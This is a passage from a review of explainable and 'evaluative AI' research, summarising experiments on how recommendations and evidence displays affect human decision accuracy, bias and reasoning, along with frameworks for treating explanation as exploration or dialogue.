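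Miller admits that actinic keratosis looks too different from the other two for a real tool to suggest all three together. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working program of this kind for images of skin cancer. According to Kornowicz, no one had tested the program with people by November 2024.

Miller would count the tool as a success if the doctor considers several diagnoses, looks for evidence against the one she favours and stays in control of what she examines. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists by Jenny Rudolph, in which the best trainees jumped to a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixated on their first diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did not do much better.

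With evaluative AI, the doctor tries to work out why the patient has these symptoms, instead of why the system gave its diagnosis, as she would with a conventional explanation. She could therefore use the tool very well while learning little about how it works. She still needs some beliefs about the tool, because its evidence comes from a trained model and may be wrong.

Le and colleagues calculate the evidence with a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a feature *x*,

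woe(*h*, *x*) = log [ *P*(*x* | *h*) / *P*(*x* | not *h*) ].

If 60% of basal cell carcinomas bleed and 15% of other lesions do, bleeding is four times as likely in a basal cell carcinoma, and its weight is log 4, or about 1.39. If 20% of basal cell carcinomas are asymmetric and 50% of other lesions are, asymmetry has a weight of log 0.4, or about −0.92. The total is 0.47, which mildly favours basal cell carcinoma. If the two features are independent, a doctor who began with a probability of 20% should raise it to about 29%.

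When all the hypotheses start out equally likely, the system predicts the one with the highest total weight of evidence. A person who adds up all the evidence will therefore arrive at the recommendation that the designers hid from her. She can improve on it only by weighing some of the evidence differently. For example, a doctor might disregard dense hair around a lesion because she knows it is irrelevant, even if the model gives it a large weight.

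### Two experiments with different results

Le and colleagues had 302 people judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, based on six features such as age and location. The AI was wrong about half of the houses. One group saw its recommendation and the evidence for it, a second saw the same evidence without the recommendation, and a third saw the evidence about all three prices, also without a recommendation. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and the truth, so lower is better.

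| | Recommendation and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence about every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

People who saw the evidence about every price made the best judgments and took no longer than the others. In a second experiment, 95 people did the same task and explained their choices in writing. Those who saw evidence about every price referred to the evidence more often than the other groups did, and some noticed when two prices had similarly strong support. Seeing the evidence for and against each price helped this group compare prices, but it did not help them notice misleading evidence. When the evidence pointed to a medium price for a house whose price was actually high,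 all of them chose medium.

The AI was often wrong, which also gave an advantage to designs that make people rely on it less. If the percentages in the table held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, people given recommendations would be right at least 74% of the time, and people given the evidence about every price would be right at most 73% of the time.

Kornowicz tested a version closer to Miller's proposal, in which people saw the evidence only if they pressed a button. 375 people in Germany estimated how likely it was that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age and education.

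| Help from the AI | Brier score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and averages based on four judgements per person are imprecise. Still, there is no sign that the evaluative design helped. The group that used it scored close to 0.25, which anyone could get by answering 50% every time. About 63% of that group opened all the evidence in every round, so most of them at least looked at it.

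The two experiments' results may differ because one AI was more accurate than the other. Kornowicz's AI was right about 15 of the 20 individuals in the pool of cases, so participants who followed its recommendations did fairly well. Following the AI in the house-price experiment led to a wrong answer half the time. The evidence was also harder to use in Kornowicz's experiment because participants had to weigh 20 characteristics instead of six.

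Kornowicz also asked people how they had decided. Of those without an AI, 92% mentioned at least one of the individuals' characteristics, compared with 55% of those with evaluative AI. Kornowicz suggests that people with an AI left part of the thinking to it. But they also had the AI to write about, so their short descriptions may have left out characteristics they had considered.

### Scoring reasoning apart from its result

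Whether someone gets the right answer is an imperfect guide to how well they reasoned. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, try to measure people's decision process separately from their accuracy. Their 290 participants in the United Kingdom judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of which were misleading clues.

They used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell real themes from false ones (sensitivity, *d′*) from the amount of evidence she requires before she says yes (the criterion, *c*):

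*d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [ *Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*) ].

*H* is the share of real themes she accepts, *F* is the share of false themes she accepts, and *Z* converts each share into a position on a normal curve. Suppose Anna accepts 80% of real themes and 40% of false ones, while Ben accepts 60% and 20%. If half of the themes are real, both are right 70% of the time and have a sensitivity of 1.09. But Anna's criterion is −0.29 and Ben's is 0.29. If they were detectives, Anna would accuse more innocent people and Ben would let more guilty people go, even though they would be equally accurate.

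The AI in the experiment was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the designs, but the criterion did. People without AI had a cautious criterion of about 1.16. The criterion was 0.19 lower among people who saw recommendations and 0.34 lower among those who also saw explanations. It was only 0.09 lower among people who could explore evidence without a recommendation, which was not a significant difference. Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations introduce a "hidden bias".

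Calling the change a bias assumes that the original criterion was better. People without AI were so cautious that they must have rejected many real themes, and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Whether this is an improvement depends on which kind of mistake does more harm. The case against recommendations is also weaker than it looks, because the criterion was only 0.10 lower with a plain recommendation than with evidence alone, and the standard errors were 0.06.

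Researchers calculate the criterion from people's answers, so it does not measure their reasoning directly. Two people with the same criterion could be relying on different words. The decision-theoretic measures of beliefs and decisions have the same limitation. Participants in this experiment also had to pick out the words that supported a theme, and scoring those choices separately would come closer to testing their reasons.

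### Explaining as exploration

Evaluative AI draws on Charles Peirce's idea of abduction, reasoning from a surprising observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Logicians often treat abduction as a single inference that a hypothesis is probably true because it explains the facts better than any other. Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller (2020), in *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process*, argue that Peirce meant an activity that takes time and has five parts.

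A refused loan applicant might go through all five steps. She is surprised, because a colleague on the same salary got the loan. She thinks of possible reasons, such as her debts, her short employment history or a clerical error. She judges how plausible each one is, given what she knows, and settles on her employment history. Finally, she keeps testing that conclusion and reconsiders it when someone who started work last month gets a loan. The bank's letter can help her at any of these steps, but it cannot do the reasoning for her.

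*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* rejects the "spoon feeding" view, on which a system delivers an explanation and the user absorbs it. People try to make sense of a system whatever its designers give them. The paper cites education research in which explaining material to oneself or others improved learning. Treating explanations as support for the user's own reasoning fits the definition of real belief well, because the applicant reaches her conclusion by her own inferences and keeps it open to contrary evidence. But the education research does not show which explanations of AI systems encourage such reasoning.

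*Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (Hoffman and others, 2023) presents a scale that ranks explanations by how far they support this kind of sense-making. Hoffman and others applied it to 34 systems from 33 articles, scoring each system by the highest level that any part of its explanation reached.

| Level | What the recipient gets | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Features | What the system looked at, such as a heatmap | 9 |
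| 2. Successes | Cases it got right | 3 |
| 3. Failures | Cases it got wrong | 2 |
| 4. AI reasoning | The rules by which it decides | 6 |
| 5. Diagnosis of failures | Why it got cases wrong | 0 |
| 6. Exploration | How its output would change with a different input | 12 |
| 7. Interactive adaptation | A way to give feedback that improves the system or its explanations | 2 |

The scores in the table come from the article's descriptions of the systems. Those descriptions place 14 systems at the top two levels, but the article's conclusion mentions only 11 reports at those levels. The scoring also required a lot of judgement. The first two raters initially agreed on only about half of the scores, and the team revised the definitions and discussed the disagreements until everyone agreed.

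A system can score highly without letting the recipient explore anything. One level 6 system fills in ready-made sentences, such as one telling an applicant with an income of $30,000 that she would have been offered the loan if she had earned $45,000. This sentence does not by itself let her ask whether $40,000 or another year in her job would have been enough.

The order of the levels is also uncertain. The earlier version, in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, ranked examples of failures above the AI's reasoning and put diagnoses of failures at the top. Neither order is based on a comparison of what recipients learned. Hoffman and his co-authors themselves ask whether explanations at higher levels give people richer mental models. Afroogh and colleagues cite the study as showing that interactive adaptation contributes most to understanding, but the study classified published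 systems and did not test anyone's understanding.

### Explanations as a dialogue

Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, also treat explaining as an interaction rather than a transfer of information. They hold that an explanation's quality depends on its faithfulness and on how well it suits the participants' goals, tools and circumstances. They apply this framework to feature attribution, interface design and classroom lessons about AI. On their view, the same bar chart could be a good explanation for a loan officer who has the applicant's file and a colleague to ask, but a poor one for the applicant reading it alone. This view is realistic, but it makes explanations harder to compare across studies. Someone also has to decide whose goals count, since the bank may mainly want to end its correspondence with the applicant.

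In a dialogue, the recipient can also correct the system. Rago and Martinez (2024), in *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory*, use the logic of belief revision to work out how a system should respond. They represent what it "knows" as a set of past decisions and a set of general rules that explain them. A user gives feedback as a new rule, such as that the bank should not refuse seasonal workers with large savings. If the new rule conflicts with the old ones, the system has to decide which to change:

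- While developers are still building the system, the user's rule takes priority.
- When a group of users is evaluating it, the system balances the new rule against what it already has.
- After its release to the public, the existing rules take priority.

In each case, the system should lose as little information as possible when it revises its rules. Earlier logical accounts instead described how a recipient revises her beliefs.

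Rago and Martinez allow the explanatory rules to be imperfect. If the model refused 95 of the 100 known applicants covered by a "refuse" rule, the rule meets a threshold of 0.95 but not one of 0.99. They also accept that the rules may diverge from the original model as users give feedback. This could mislead a loan officer who has corrected a rule. The explanation would now match his view, but it would no longer describe how the model decides unless developers had also changed the model.

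Another method builds the recipient's way of thinking into the explanation from the start. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, applied it to a classifier that detects fake reviews. The method has six steps:

1. Specify the classifier.
2. Find out how people think about the task.
3. Have a language model explain the classifier's output in those terms.
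4. Decide what the explanation should achieve.
5. Have a language model adapt it to that goal and to the user's situation.
6. Test the result with people.

Ten interviewees said they judge reviews by looking for details of personal experience, a coherent story, believable emotions and signs of the reviewer's intentions. The researchers wrote these cues into the language model's instructions. Another 166 people compared the model's written explanations to highlighted words, and rated the written explanations as easier to understand and more satisfying, persuasive, trustworthy and helpful for decisions.

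Such explanations may be plausible without being faithful. Naveed and her co-authors prefer them partly because highlighted words often reflect statistical patterns that mean nothing to users. But if the classifier relied on those patterns, an explanation that cites unconvincing emotions may misstate how it classified the review. The ratings cannot show whether an explanation is faithful, and a more persuasive explanation would make the problem worse. Asking people to predict the classifier's output on new reviews would be a better test.

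Designers can show the recipient where the system's reasoning differs from hers, instead of making the explanation match her thinking. *Human-centred explanations for artificial intelligence systems* (2024) describes an interface in which people state their preferences and compare them with those behind a computer's recommendation. After a trial, the researchers believed that users could appreciate the contrast. Seeing the difference could help correct people's tendency to assume that a system judges as they do.

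### Effort and expertise

Miller's audience overwhelmingly preferred Prudence, but the people who used cognitive forcing disliked the designs that made them think. People can want an adviser who asks hard questions and still find it tiring to answer them all day. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision when they explored evidence without a recommendation, compared with 28.9 seconds when they just saw a recommendation. Kornowicz offered a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy, but more than a third of the people with evaluative AI still left some of the evidence unopened.

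Miller concedes that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too. He recommends evaluative AI only for important and infrequent decisions for which a person is accountable, and accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions made in bulk. On that view, a doctor examining a puzzling lesion is a suitable user, but an employee processing hundreds of routine loan applications is not. The refused applicant has good reason to put effort into weighing the evidence, since she has only one application to think about, but she knows much less about lending than the doctor knows about skin.

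The experiments by Le, Kornowicz, Benk and their co-authors all used laypeople, so they provide little evidence about experts. Benk and Miller write that experts are just as susceptible to hidden bias as novices, but their "experts" were participants who knew more about the task. They found that this knowledge did not affect the criterion overall, but to support their claim, they would need to show that recommendations shifted the criterion by the same amount in people with more and less knowledge.

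Making experts reason more deliberately can also waste their expertise. Miller cites a study of diagnosis in gastroenterology in which intuition significantly outperformed methodically testing hypotheses. Le and colleagues report that radiologists who formed their own judgement first were less likely to use an AI's advice, even when the AI was more accurate than they were. Committing to an answer first may still protect novices from bad recommendations.
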